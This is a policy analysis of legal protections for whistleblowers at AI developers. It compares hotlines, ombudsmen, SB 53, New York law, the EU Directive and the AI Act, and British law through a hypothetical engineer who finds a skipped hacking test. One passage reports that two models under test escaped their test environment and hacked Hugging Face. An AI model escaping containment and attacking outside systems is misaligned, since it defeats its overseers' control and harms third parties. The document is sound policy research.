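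Others want the government to run the hotline. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, asked California to recommend a secure hotline or office for AI whistleblowers. They expect that without one, officials would have no clear procedure for handling a report, and important information might go unused. They think companies would benefit too, because a dedicated office would be less likely to leak their trade secrets.

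LawAI recommends something similar for federal law and notes that Congress has already provided for such reporting processes in railroads and other transportation. It suggests that a government channel would do more to ease companies' worries about trade secrets if it were the only route the law protected. That would be bad for the engineer, because if the office ignored her report, she would have no protection when she took it anywhere else.

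The whistleblower office proposed in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* could also advise people who aren't sure they have reasonable cause to suspect a violation. However, it would belong to a program that pays whistleblowers a share of the sanctions their tips produce. An employee who called for advice would be talking to people with an interest in building a case, a problem the FAA avoided by bringing in NASA.

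Some proposals follow ASRS more closely and would collect incident reports so that the whole industry can learn from them. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a voluntary AI Incident Reporting Hub that would cover situations likely to cause harm as well as actual harm. *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, proposes letting contributors to the hub reveal their identity only to its staff. ARI argues that existing AI incident databases mostly collect cases that have already been in the news because they can't legally guarantee confidentiality. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites a related argument by the scholar Chatzipanagiotis, who wants the European Union to separate incident reporting from liability and set up independent investigators, as aviation does.

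The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, has proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange, mainly for security incidents. In CircleID's *SAFE for Whom*, a pilot who once filed an ASRS report writes that the comparison with aviation is sound, because developers need somewhere to share failures without each report leading to a lawsuit or a public-relations crisis. That would help a company that wants to disclose a problem, but the engineer's company may prefer to keep the skipped test secret.

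### What an ombudsman could add

An ombudsman could raise an engineer's concern with the company. Many universities and large companies have an organizational ombudsman, who hears employees' concerns off the record. The International Ombuds Association, the profession's main body, expects ombudsmen to be independent of ordinary management and to take neither the employee's side nor the company's. Ombudsmen keep conversations confidential and work informally, so they make no rulings and carry out no formal investigations.

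The engineer could tell an ombudsman about the skipped test, and the two could agree on what to do next. The ombudsman might then ask the head of safety to check that the test results for every model released that year are complete. This could reveal the gap without drawing attention to the five people who know about it. But the head of safety could ignore the request, and the ombudsman would have no power to enforce it.

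An ombudsman on the company's payroll knows whom to ask and may get an answer the same day, but the company can cut her budget or close her office. An outside ombudsman paid by several developers would depend less on any one of them, and could notice when employees of different companies had the same worry. The developers would have to agree in advance to answer questions and to let their staff share confidential information with an outsider. CHIRP already works somewhat like this in aviation, following up on people's concerns from outside the companies that employ them.

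An ombudsman's promise of confidentiality is less secure in an American court than a lawyer's. Federal judges decide case by case whether to recognize new privileges, and they have disagreed about one for ombudsmen. In 1991, in *Kientzy v. McDonnell Douglas*, a trial court in Missouri protected conversations with the ombudsman of an aircraft manufacturer. Six years later, in *Carman v. McDonnell Douglas*, a federal appeals court refused to recognize the privilege for the same company, because the company had not shown that an ombudsman resolves workplace disputes better than other methods. If an employee sued for retaliation, a court might therefore order the ombudsman to reveal what the employee had said. In *Carman*, though, the former employee wanted the ombudsman's records and the company tried to withhold them.

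Professional standards also allow ombudsmen to break confidentiality when they see an imminent risk of serious harm. This exception seldom matters in a dispute over pay or a rude manager, but an AI insider may be calling because she fears serious harm. Before she started talking, she would need to know how the ombudsman interprets the exception.

Ombudsmen usually protect people by keeping few records, but this can leave an employee unable to prove that she raised a concern. The identification strip in ASRS solves a similar problem. An AI hotline could give the employee a dated receipt and then routinely destroy its own record of her name. She could later prove when she had reported, and the hotline would hold fewer records that a court could demand. In a retaliation case, she would also have to show that her employer knew about the report, which the receipt would not prove.

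### How far the comparison with aviation holds

An AI hotline would have far fewer reports to learn from. ASRS receives about four times as many reports in a working day as Psst received requests for support in its first year. At ASRS's rate of one alert for every 278 reports, a hotline with 100 reports a year would issue an alert about every three years. An AI hotline would probably issue alerts at a higher rate, since an employee who risks calling is likely to have seen something more serious than a confusing sign.

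With so few reports, removing names also protects people less. A report that a crew misread a sign at a busy airport could have come from any of hundreds of flights. But if a hotline disclosed that a developer had released a model without its promised hacking test, readers would have only a few developers to consider, and the employer of the engineer who reported it would have five suspects. The hotline could wait until it had heard about skipped tests at several developers and publish only a yearly total, but that would come too late to help with that release.

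ASRS can often send its alerts to someone other than the pilot's employer, such as an airport. If an engineer at an AI developer reported a missing test, the alert would have to go to the employer the engineer fears, because that company would have to run the test.

The waiver would be even harder to copy. It rewards pilots for admitting their own mistakes, but the engineer has made no mistake and has no license to lose. SB 53 penalizes companies, so if California waived the penalties for prompt reporting, it would give companies rather than employees a new reason to report. Even the colleagues who skipped the test would not qualify under the aviation rules, because they skipped it deliberately to meet a release date.

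These objections are weaker for small technical failures. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues that organizations using AI should make it easy to report near misses, and learn from workarounds and odd behavior before anything serious happens. Such events may be common. *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents* (Common Dreams, September 2026) described investigations into enough AI security incidents that they could fill a shared database. But the companies were already investigating those incidents, and a database of them would not necessarily reveal a manager's decision to skip a test.

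Aviation's use of expert readers would be easier to copy. The ASRS staff have more than 600 years of aviation experience between them. Former employees of AI developers could read reports for an AI hotline, but many own shares in their old companies or have signed confidentiality agreements, and their knowledge may be out of date within a year or two.

Defenders of a hotline can reply that it could be useful without working like ASRS, because even informal advice may catch a problem early. Suppose the engineer calls on the day she finds the empty results folder. An expert could prompt her that day to look for an equivalent test by another team, whereas the same advice through Third Opinion could take weeks. She could then raise the matter with her colleagues as an ordinary technical question, before anyone has made an accusation.

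This is a good argument for an advice line, which can work without thousands of reports or a penalty to waive. But the engineer has to be able to describe the problem. The federal trade secret immunity would let her tell a government hotline more than a nonprofit one if she suspected a violation of law, but she would have to be careful with both if she suspected only a danger.

A caller would also have to trust whoever answered. In 2024, Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks the safety practices of AI developers, offered their employees confidential calls as an experiment. In the comments on his post, *Safety consultations for AI lab employees*, a reader asked for strong evidence that people could trust him, since they would be risking a lot by talking to him. He replied that he couldn't really provide it, though another reader vouched for him. ASRS earned its reputation over decades by handling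 more than two million reports, and an AI hotline would have few callers to help it build one.

### What existed by December 2026

By December 2026, employees of AI developers appear to have had neither a hotline modeled on aviation's ASRS nor an independent ombudsman. They had company-run hotlines, nonprofit services such as Third Opinion, and channels run by government enforcers, including the European AI Office's reporting tool. The new "hotline" described in Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026) is for AI agents to report one another. In August 2026, Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to improve and pass the federal proposals on AI whistleblowers.

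New York came closest to a government hotline. In September 2026, the state's attorney general, Letitia James, urged workers at AI companies to report unsafe or illegal practices through her office's whistleblower portal, which accepts anonymous reports. The appeal covered any worker with relevant inside knowledge, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). From January 1, 2027, the RAISE Act will also require a new state office to let developers and the public report critical safety incidents, including those involving a model used only inside a company (IRMI). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) places the office in the Department of Financial Services.

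James's office will be able to sue developers that break the act. That may encourage the engineer to write to it, since she wants someone to make the company run the test. It may discourage a colleague who left out a test by mistake and wants others to learn from it, because her report could lead to a lawsuit against her employer.

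## Which recipients American law protects

American anti-retaliation laws list the people and bodies an employee may report to. If she tells anyone else, her employer can usually punish her, however serious the danger. An invitation from New York Attorney General Letitia James to use the state's whistleblower portal does not by itself stop a California employer from dismissing an engineer who uses it. Congress has never passed a general anti-retaliation law for private companies. According to LawAI, their employees rely on state laws, federal laws for single industries such as railroads, and court rulings against dismissals that violate public policy. It is hard to predict how courts will apply those rulings to a new case.

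### How a list of recipients decided *Digital Realty v. Somers*

Paul Somers, a vice president at the data center company Digital Realty, told senior managers that he suspected violations of securities law, and the company dismissed him soon afterwards. He sued under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which forbids retaliation against whistleblowers and gives those who win double their lost pay. But the act defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information about a securities violation to the SEC. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the act did not protect Somers, because he had not told the SEC.

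The SEC's rule treated people who reported only to their employer as whistleblowers, and a lower court had accepted it, but the Supreme Court held that the definition in the statute excluded them. The Court did not have to decide whether anyone had broken securities law or why the company had dismissed Somers. An older law, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, does protect reports to a supervisor, but it required a complaint to the Department of Labor within 180 days, and Somers had not filed one.

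Somers lost because he told only his managers. The laws that matter most to AI employees do protect reports to managers, but an employee who told only a nonprofit could still lose, because those laws may not protect reports to nonprofits.

### SB 53's four recipients

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) forbids AI developers to retaliate against a "covered employee" for giving certain information to any of these recipients:

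- the state attorney general, including through the attorney general's whistleblower hotline
- a federal authority
- a person with authority over the employee
- another covered employee who has authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem

A developer also may not adopt a policy or sign a contract that prevents such a report. The list includes no nonprofits, outside evaluators, lawyers or journalists. The act does not define "federal authority", and the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* warns that the term may not include members of Congress.

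A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control over a model that injures someone, and certain thefts of model weights. Read broadly, the definition could cover everyone who works on information security, since they help prevent theft, or, read narrowly, only the safety staff who deal with catastrophic risks. The Institute thinks most employees whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered, but a court may have to decide. An engineer who builds the product and happens to see an empty results folder may not be covered.

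The employee must have reasonable cause to believe one of two things. The first is that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. Besides meeting the act's threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, the harm must come from a single incident in which a model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
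- carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The skipped test concerns cyberattacks directed by a human. This definition excludes such attacks however much damage they could do, so the engineer probably cannot rely on the danger alone. The definition also excludes a model that might kill hundreds of people in unrelated accidents.

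SB 53 also protects an employee who reports what she reasonably believes is a violation of the act itself. A large developer, meaning one with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, violates the act if it does not comply with its own published safety framework or makes a materially misleading statement about complying. This ground suits the engineer better because, if the framework calls for the test, she can report a violation without estimating how many people a hacker might hurt. The company could reply that the act's frameworks concern only catastrophic risks, so a promise to test for human-directed hacking has no legal force. She might keep her protection even if a court agreed, because she needs only reasonable cause for her belief.

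The Institute criticizes SB 53 for not requiring the attorney general to keep reports confidential, though an older law partly fills this gap for the hotline. That law requires officials to keep a caller's identity and employer confidential during the initial review, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from public-records requests, but the attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From January 2027, the attorney general must send lawmakers an annual summary of the reports with identifying details removed.

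### The company's anonymous channel

Large developers must also run an internal process through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must give the reporting employee monthly updates on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. AIWI had found no commitment in OpenAI's policy to give the board regular figures, so the law requires more here than the company had promised.

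The act does not require companies to give employees a way to check that the channel is anonymous, and it does not expressly forbid a company to try to identify who made a report. It also does not specify who should run the channel, so the company's own lawyers could run it. If a company opens the channel only to covered employees, it has fewer people to suspect when a report comes in.

SB 53 lets an employee use the channel if she believes in good faith that she is reporting a danger or violation, but it protects her from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. As the Institute for Law & AI points out, an employee with an honest but poorly founded worry could therefore use the channel properly, lose her anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 if the company punishes her.

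### What a protected employee can win

Under SB 53, as Ganz and Koch recommend, the burden of proof shifts to the developer once the employee shows that her report contributed to her punishment.

She can also ask a court for an injunction while the case is under way. The judge must issue an appropriate order if there is reasonable cause to believe that the developer broke the law, and must consider whether punishing her would scare her colleagues out of speaking up. The order stays in force if the developer appeals. An injunction may be the most useful remedy for an engineer on a visa, who cannot wait years for a verdict.

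If she wins, the court can order the developer to pay her attorney's fees. Whether she can also recover damages is less certain. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticizes SB 53 for not providing compensatory or punitive damages and predicts lawsuits over what relief is available. The Institute for Law & AI, however, expects a successful whistleblower to be entitled to damages, and the act preserves remedies under other California laws.

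The state can fine an employer up to $10,000 for each violation of the whistleblower rules, which is 0.002% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. The maximum fine for breaking SB 53's other rules is $1 million, so a developer could be fined a hundred times more for skipping a promised test than for punishing the employee who reported it.

### Labor Code section 1102.5

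California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects far more people. It covers employees in any job or industry who have reasonable cause to believe they are reporting a violation of law. According to Counsel Stack's *California § 1102.5* (2026), an employer may not have a policy that stops employees from reporting such a violation to a government or law enforcement agency, a person with authority over them, or a colleague with authority to investigate it. The section also protects employees who testify before a public body holding an investigation, hearing or inquiry.

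SB 53 may help the engineer most through this older law. A large developer that ignores its own framework now breaks state law, so any employee can report it under section 1102.5, and SB 53 expressly preserves that right for employees who are not "covered". The engineer therefore does not have to show that she works in a safety role.

An employee who reports a suspected violation of law also has a wider choice of officials. SB 53's list leaves out California's Office of Emergency Services, even though developers must report critical safety incidents there. But the office can receive reports of violations under section 1102.5 because it is a government agency. New York's attorney general probably can too, because the section does not specify which government an agency must belong to. A letter to the attorney general about a suspected breach of SB 53 would therefore be safer than one about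 a danger that breaks no law.

Section 1102.5 does not list nonprofits, outside evaluators or the press either. However, it forbids an employer to punish an employee because it believes she has gone to the government or may do so. If the company learned that the engineer had talked to Psst and fired her to keep her from going to the attorney general, she might have a claim. She would have to prove that this was the reason, and the company could respond that it fired her for sharing confidential information with Psst.

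An employee who wins under section 1102.5 may get back her job, benefits and lost wages, according to Foothill College's *Whistleblower Posting Notice*. Another California law, SB 497, presumes that a punishment within 90 days of a protected report is retaliation unless the employer shows otherwise. Neither section 1102.5 nor SB 53 covers contractors. The Institute suggests that someone who works full-time for one developer on a long contract could argue that she is really an employee, but she would not know whether the argument works until a court ruled on it.

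### Why the legislature narrowed SB 53

Early drafts of SB 53 protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Amendments made between September 2 and 5, 2025, shortly before the final votes, limited protection to employees in safety roles. The Assembly committee noted that third parties such as auditors and red-teamers, who try to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses, had lost their protection. The Signals Network and Oakland Privacy, which had supported earlier drafts, objected to the final text. Federal whistleblower laws for aviation, railroads and the car industry protect contractors and cover ordinary safety hazards.

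Some changes broadened the law. An early version that LawAI analyzed protected reports of a risk only if it was a risk to more than 100 people. It also protected reports of false or misleading statements about such risks, but not reports of other violations. The enacted law lowered the number to 50 and protects reports of any violation of the act.

Employees covered by SB 53 can report a danger that has not yet hurt anyone. The Public Press also reported that the act mostly protects employees only after someone has been hurt, but that seems to be a misreading. Several kinds of critical safety incident do require actual harm, but the act uses that term to define which employees it covers.

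In a joint letter opposing the whistleblower provisions, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association objected to a special rule for one industry. They also argued that existing laws protect reports of illegal conduct because legality is a clear standard, whereas researchers working on something new may reasonably disagree about what is dangerous. This is a fair objection to a vague standard, but it does not explain why an employee should be able to report a danger when a contractor who sees the same evidence cannot. The groups also cited Sarbanes-Oxley as a law that already protects safety reports, although it mainly concerns fraud against shareholders.

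Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill, told the Public Press that companies had worried about bad publicity and trade secrets. Gandhi thought that if the law protected too many people, some would use it unfairly. The recipients listed in SB 53 are all public officials or people inside the company. The worry about secrets is therefore a better reason to exclude the press as a recipient than to deny protection to contractors, who already know the secrets and would be telling the same officials.

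Nobody outside the negotiations knows who asked for which change. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, said he could not recall the details, and his office declined to name the people involved. His staff acknowledged talks with TechNet and technical help from Anthropic.

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. In July, two models it was testing had escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without triggering any of the law's disclosure rules. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the requested changes would require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to improve security throughout development. As described, the changes would not add recipients or protect more employees. They could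 still help whistleblowers, because any employee could use section 1102.5 to report a breach of the new duties.

### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect many of the people California leaves out. Senator Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced it on May 15, 2025. It covers current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their role, and lets them report three kinds of problem:

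- a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI technology
- a violation of federal law connected with the development, deployment or use of AI
- a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security

They could take these to the attorney general, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, any member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or someone else working for the employer who they reasonably believe can investigate or stop the misconduct. The engineer could write to her senator about the skipped test without knowing whether the risk met SB 53's threshold. Sayidali and colleagues note that federal law has applied the "substantial and specific" standard to government employees for decades, and that courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe.

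The phrase "failure to appropriately respond" weakens this advantage. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, argue that an employee would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company handled it badly. A developer that added a weak safeguard after skipping the test could claim that it had responded. The bill accepts a reasonable belief, which should help the employee, but no court has interpreted "failure to appropriately respond".

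The only legal violations the bill covers are violations of federal law. If the engineer's only complaint is that her company breached SB 53, a state law, she would have to show that the breach also created a substantial and specific danger.

Employees could not waive these rights by contract, and a company could not force an employee into private arbitration before she sought relief. But the bill would not stop companies from asking for broad confidentiality agreements, which could still deter employees from reporting.

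An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Secretary of Labor. If the Secretary made no final decision within 180 days, the employee could sue in federal court and have a jury trial. If she won, she would get her job back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs.

The bill does not say whether back pay includes unvested equity. For the median Anthropic engineer, with total pay of about $557,000, excluding equity would reduce a year's double back pay from about $1.1 million to between $480,000 and $624,000. Gitau and colleagues cite a recent case, *Shah v. Skillz*, in which the court held that stock options are not wages, which weakens the argument Lessig made for the former OpenAI employees.

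Neither this bill nor a nearly identical proposal in the Senate had become law by early December 2026. According to the legislation tracker BillTrack50, the last action on this bill was its referral to a Senate committee on the day it was introduced. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered the other proposal as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote.

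Congress could also weaken the protection that California already provides. A House draft called the Great American AI Act has its own whistleblower provisions and would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft would also override state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). If Congress overrode the duty to follow a published safety framework, skipping a promised test might no longer break any law. The engineer could then lose her protection even if section 1102.5 did not change.

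### New York's RAISE Act and the law behind it

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it, protected employees and contractors who reported problems at AI developers. The version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 relies instead on the state's existing whistleblower law, according to the Public Press. An AI employee in New York therefore has to look outside the act to find out whom she can report problems to.

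She may still be better protected than a colleague in California. The existing law, section 740 of New York's Labor Law, covers current and former employees and individual contractors. They can report a violation of law, or a practice they reasonably believe poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The Institute for Law & AI notes that significant harm to one person is enough.

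The law protects reports to supervisors and to public bodies, including regulators, the police, legislatures and members of Congress. An employee must normally make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body. An anonymous internal report might not help her, because she may later have to prove that she made it. She need not tell the employer first if, for example, she reasonably fears an imminent and serious danger to the public or expects her supervisor to destroy evidence. The engineer works in California, so she probably could not use this law even if she reported to New York's attorney general.

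### The recipients compared

The table assumes that an employee is reporting something the law covers. "Unprotected" means the law does not protect her for telling that recipient, though she might still have a claim under court-made rules.

None of these laws lists lawyers as recipients, but attorney-client privilege protects an employee's conversation with a lawyer, and federal law excuses some disclosures of trade secrets to lawyers. A court might also treat a request for legal advice as part of preparing a protected report. The federal bill protects reports to people "working for the employer" who have authority to investigate, so it is unclear whether reports to outside evaluators are covered. An evaluator under contract to the developer might fit that description, but a nonprofit without such a contract would not.

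| Recipient | SB 53 | California Labor Code 1102.5 | New York Labor Law 740 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not yet law) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Protected | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| Regulator or attorney general | Protected for California's attorney general and federal authorities | Protected | Protected, usually after telling the employer | Protected |
| Congress | Unclear | Unclear, except for testimony to an inquiry | Protected, usually after telling the employer | Protected |
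| Lawyer | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Nonprofit | Unprotected | Unprotected | Unprotected | Unprotected |
| Outside evaluator | Unprotected | Unprotected | Unprotected | Unclear |
| Press | Unprotected | Unprotected | Unprotected | Unprotected |

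## Which recipients European and British law protects

American whistleblower laws list the permitted recipients of a disclosure and leave out nonprofits. European Union law protects an insider who publishes what she knows under certain conditions, and British law can protect her for telling almost anyone. The European and British laws would probably not help the engineer in California, because they mainly govern employment in Europe. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have European offices. Suppose she works in her company's Dublin office when she finds the empty results folder.

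### What the EU Directive protects

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive (*Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2019) requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law in certain areas, including product safety, consumer protection and data protection. Breaches can include lawful acts that defeat the purpose of a rule. It covers contractors, shareholders, board members, trainees, job applicants and former staff as well as employees.

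The engineer must have reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and that the Directive covers it. She can then use any of three routes:

- **An internal report.** A company with at least 50 workers must have a reporting channel, acknowledge her report within seven days and tell her what it is doing within another three months.
- **An external report to a public authority.** She can go there without telling the company first. The authority has three months to give her feedback, or six if it can justify the delay.
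- **A public disclosure.** The Directive protects this only under the conditions in Article 15.

Under Article 15, an employee can go public if she has reported to an authority, with or without telling the company first, and nobody took appropriate action in time. She can go public immediately if she reasonably believes the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage. She can also do so if she reasonably believes that reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation or achieve little, for instance because someone might destroy the evidence.

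A missing test is weak evidence of imminent danger, because nobody knows what the test would have shown. The engineer would be safer reporting to an authority and waiting, although the company could keep selling the model for three to six months while she waited. If she had seen a test result showing that the model could help someone shut down hospital networks, she would have a much better case for going public at once.

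If the company punishes her, she only has to show that she made a report and suffered harm. The company must then prove that it had good reasons. In California she would first have to show that her report contributed to the punishment. No contract can take away her rights under the Directive, which also protects her from liability for breaking a confidentiality agreement or revealing a trade secret if she reasonably believed that she had to disclose the information to reveal the breach. She could therefore tell an authority that the test was missing, but might have trouble justifying a detailed account of how the test works.

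An employee who reports anonymously keeps her protection if someone later identifies her, but each EU member state decides whether companies and authorities must accept anonymous reports.

### Where a nonprofit fits

The Directive does not list nonprofits as recipients, but a nonprofit could run a company's internal channel, because Article 8 lets companies use an outside operator. The operator would need the engineer's consent to reveal her name or anything that could identify her, except where the law requires disclosure in an investigation or court case. This arrangement would be legally secure, but the company would choose the nonprofit and could replace it, and the engineer would still legally be reporting to her employer.

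The Directive also gives a "facilitator", someone who helps a whistleblower in confidence, the same protection from retaliation as the whistleblower. It defines a facilitator as a natural person, so a nonprofit does not qualify. A member of the nonprofit's staff might not qualify either, because the help has to take place "in a work-related context", which the Directive defines as work through which people learn of breaches and could suffer retaliation. A colleague who helps the engineer write her report fits that definition better than a lawyer at Psst does.

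EU member states may protect more people and organizations than the Whistleblower Directive requires. In 2022, France extended the status of facilitator to nonprofit organizations. This protects a nonprofit that helps a whistleblower, but the employee still has to make a report or disclosure that the law recognizes to be protected.

The Directive defines public disclosure as making information "available in the public domain". If a nonprofit published the engineer's account for her, she could argue that this was a public disclosure that met the conditions in Article 15. If she told the nonprofit in confidence and it published nothing, she would not have made an internal report, an external report or a public disclosure, at least on a literal reading. The Directive may therefore protect her better if she goes public than if she consults one expert organization in confidence. OpenAI's policy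 for its EU staff treats a report to a civil society organization as public disclosure, so an employee could at least argue that Article 15 covers such a report.

Trade unions have a more secure position. The Directive preserves national rules that let workers consult their union and protect them from punishment for doing so. How much an engineer can tell her union depends on the country.

### Breaches of the AI Act since August 2026

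The Directive's original list of EU laws predates the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the Directive to reports of infringements of the act and to the people who make them (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*).

Under the original text of *Article 113, EU AI Act*, most of the act, including Article 87, applied from August 2, 2026. In July 2026 the European Union adopted amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. They did not change the date for Article 87, so the Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026.

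Before that date, an insider who reported a breach of the act took a bigger legal risk. The European Commission said that until then it could not protect people who broke non-disclosure agreements, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025). Karl Koch of AIWI thought that product safety rules might already protect some reports about AI (Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*).

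The AI Act gives the engineer in Dublin a better legal basis than older EU law would have. It requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing (red-teaming). A company that skipped its hacking test may have broken this rule even if it never promised the test in its safety policy. The engineer does not have to prove a breach, because the Directive protects people who report reasonable suspicions.

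The engineer's protection still depends on national law, because a directive sets goals that member states must write their own laws to meet. They had until December 2021 to do so, but Voorhoof (2023), in *Case Law Strasbourg Halet v Luxembourg*, described many states as still failing to adopt effective laws more than a year later. A state whose law lists the EU acts it covers may also have to add the AI Act to that list. The engineer should therefore ask an Irish lawyer what Ireland's law covers before relying on the Directive.

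### The AI Office's reporting tool

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, opened an online whistleblower tool in late November 2025. Employees, contractors, shareholders and managers can use it, according to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026). They can write in any official EU language and attach documents.

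An insider can report anonymously and stay anonymous while she answers questions and follows her report's progress through a secure inbox, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The Commission told users that certified encryption protects their reports (Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* (2025)), and only a limited number of staff can read them. Pingen gives the office's deadlines as 7 and 14 working days for its first replies, and three or six months for feedback on what it has done.

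The engineer still cannot verify that the tool is anonymous, because it is an ordinary website and she cannot check what its server records. But the office can at least ask her which test and model she means.

The Commission's page on the tool gives no usage figures, so the public cannot tell whether insiders trust it or whether any report has led to an investigation.

The AI Office can do much more with a report than a nonprofit can. Since August 2, 2026, it has had powers over AI systems that a developer builds on its own models, with some exceptions. It can order a company to preserve documents, enter its premises in the EU, ask staff for explanations and impose fines. In the engineer's case, an order to preserve documents might stop anyone from deleting the message that gave the release date as the reason for skipping the test. The office can also appoint independent experts, so an outside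 evaluator could examine the evidence with official backing.

Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, describes a separate complaints tool that organizations as well as individuals can use to report suspected infringements involving AI systems to the office. Complainants must give their names, but the office treats complaints confidentially, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*. A nonprofit could therefore report the missing test in its own name without naming the engineer. The office would not know who she was, but if the company learned the details, it could still narrow the source to five people. If it identified her, she would have to convince a court that the Directive protected her for telling the nonprofit.

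### Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act

British law sets stricter conditions for protecting a worker the further the recipient of her disclosure is from her employer, and it has no fixed list of permitted recipients. The *Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998* added these protections to the *Employment Rights Act 1996*. They apply in England, Wales and Scotland and cover many contractors and agency workers as well as employees.

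A worker must first make a "qualifying disclosure". According to the FCA, Britain's financial regulator, she must reasonably believe that she is acting in the public interest and that her information tends to show a listed kind of failure, such as a breach of a legal obligation or a danger to anyone's health or safety. The failure can happen abroad and break foreign law, so an engineer in London could report a breach of California's SB 53 or the EU's AI Act.

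What else she has to show depends on whom she tells:

- **Her employer.** There are no further conditions. If the company's own procedure authorizes her to tell an outside body, the law treats this as telling the company, under section 43C of the *Employment Rights Act 1996*.
- **A legal adviser.** She only has to be seeking legal advice. The adviser can work for a nonprofit.
- **A prescribed person.** This is a regulator or other recipient that the government has put on an official list for certain subjects. She must reasonably believe that the failure falls within that recipient's subjects and that her information is substantially true.
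- **Anyone else, under section 43G.** She must meet several more conditions, but the recipient can be a nonprofit, an outside evaluator or a journalist.
- **Anyone else, under section 43H.** Fewer conditions apply, but the failure has to be exceptionally serious.

The rule on authorized procedures could give the signatories of the 2024 letter much of what they wanted. If a developer named an independent organization in its whistleblowing policy, a British employee who told that organization about a danger would have the same legal protection as if she had told her manager. This would require the developer's agreement but no new legislation.

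Staff at the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, would understand a missing hacking test better than most regulators would. In 2025, the list of prescribed persons included neither the institute nor any regulator with general responsibility for the safety of AI models. The government can add a body by order, without a new act of Parliament. Unless it has added the institute since, an employee who reports there must meet the conditions for telling anyone else, even though the institute is part of the government.

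The Protection for Whistleblowing Bill, which Baroness Kramer introduced in the House of Lords in 2022, would have replaced these rules and created an Office of the Whistleblower, but it did not become law. The Employment Rights Act 2025 made clear that the law can protect reports of sexual harassment but did not widen the choice of recipients.

### The engineer in London

Suppose now that the engineer works in the company's London office. On Monday she tells her manager about the skipped test, and he tells her to drop it. On Friday she describes it to a nonprofit that employs AI researchers.

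Section 43G of the *Employment Rights Act 1996* requires the employee to reasonably believe that her information is substantially true. She probably meets this requirement because she has seen the empty folder and the message about the release date, but she should check whether another team ran a similar test. She must not be acting for personal gain. She must also meet one of three further conditions, and she has already met one because she told her manager substantially the same thing on Monday.

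Finally, it must be reasonable in all the circumstances for her to tell the nonprofit. An employment tribunal would consider who the recipient is, how serious the failure is and whether it is still going on. It would also consider how the company responded to her first report and whether she followed the company's procedures. She could more easily defend telling a nonprofit that understands the test and keeps her information confidential than telling a newspaper. The company could argue that four days was too little time to act, but her manager's answer weakens that argument.

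If she goes to the nonprofit without telling the company, she has to meet one of the other two conditions. The first is that she reasonably believed the company would punish her for reporting to it or to a prescribed person, and she would need evidence for this, such as the treatment of a colleague who complained. The second applies only if no prescribed person covers the failure, and requires that she reasonably expected someone to hide or destroy the evidence after an internal report. As long as Britain has no prescribed person for AI safety, the second condition makes it somewhat easier for her to go to a nonprofit.

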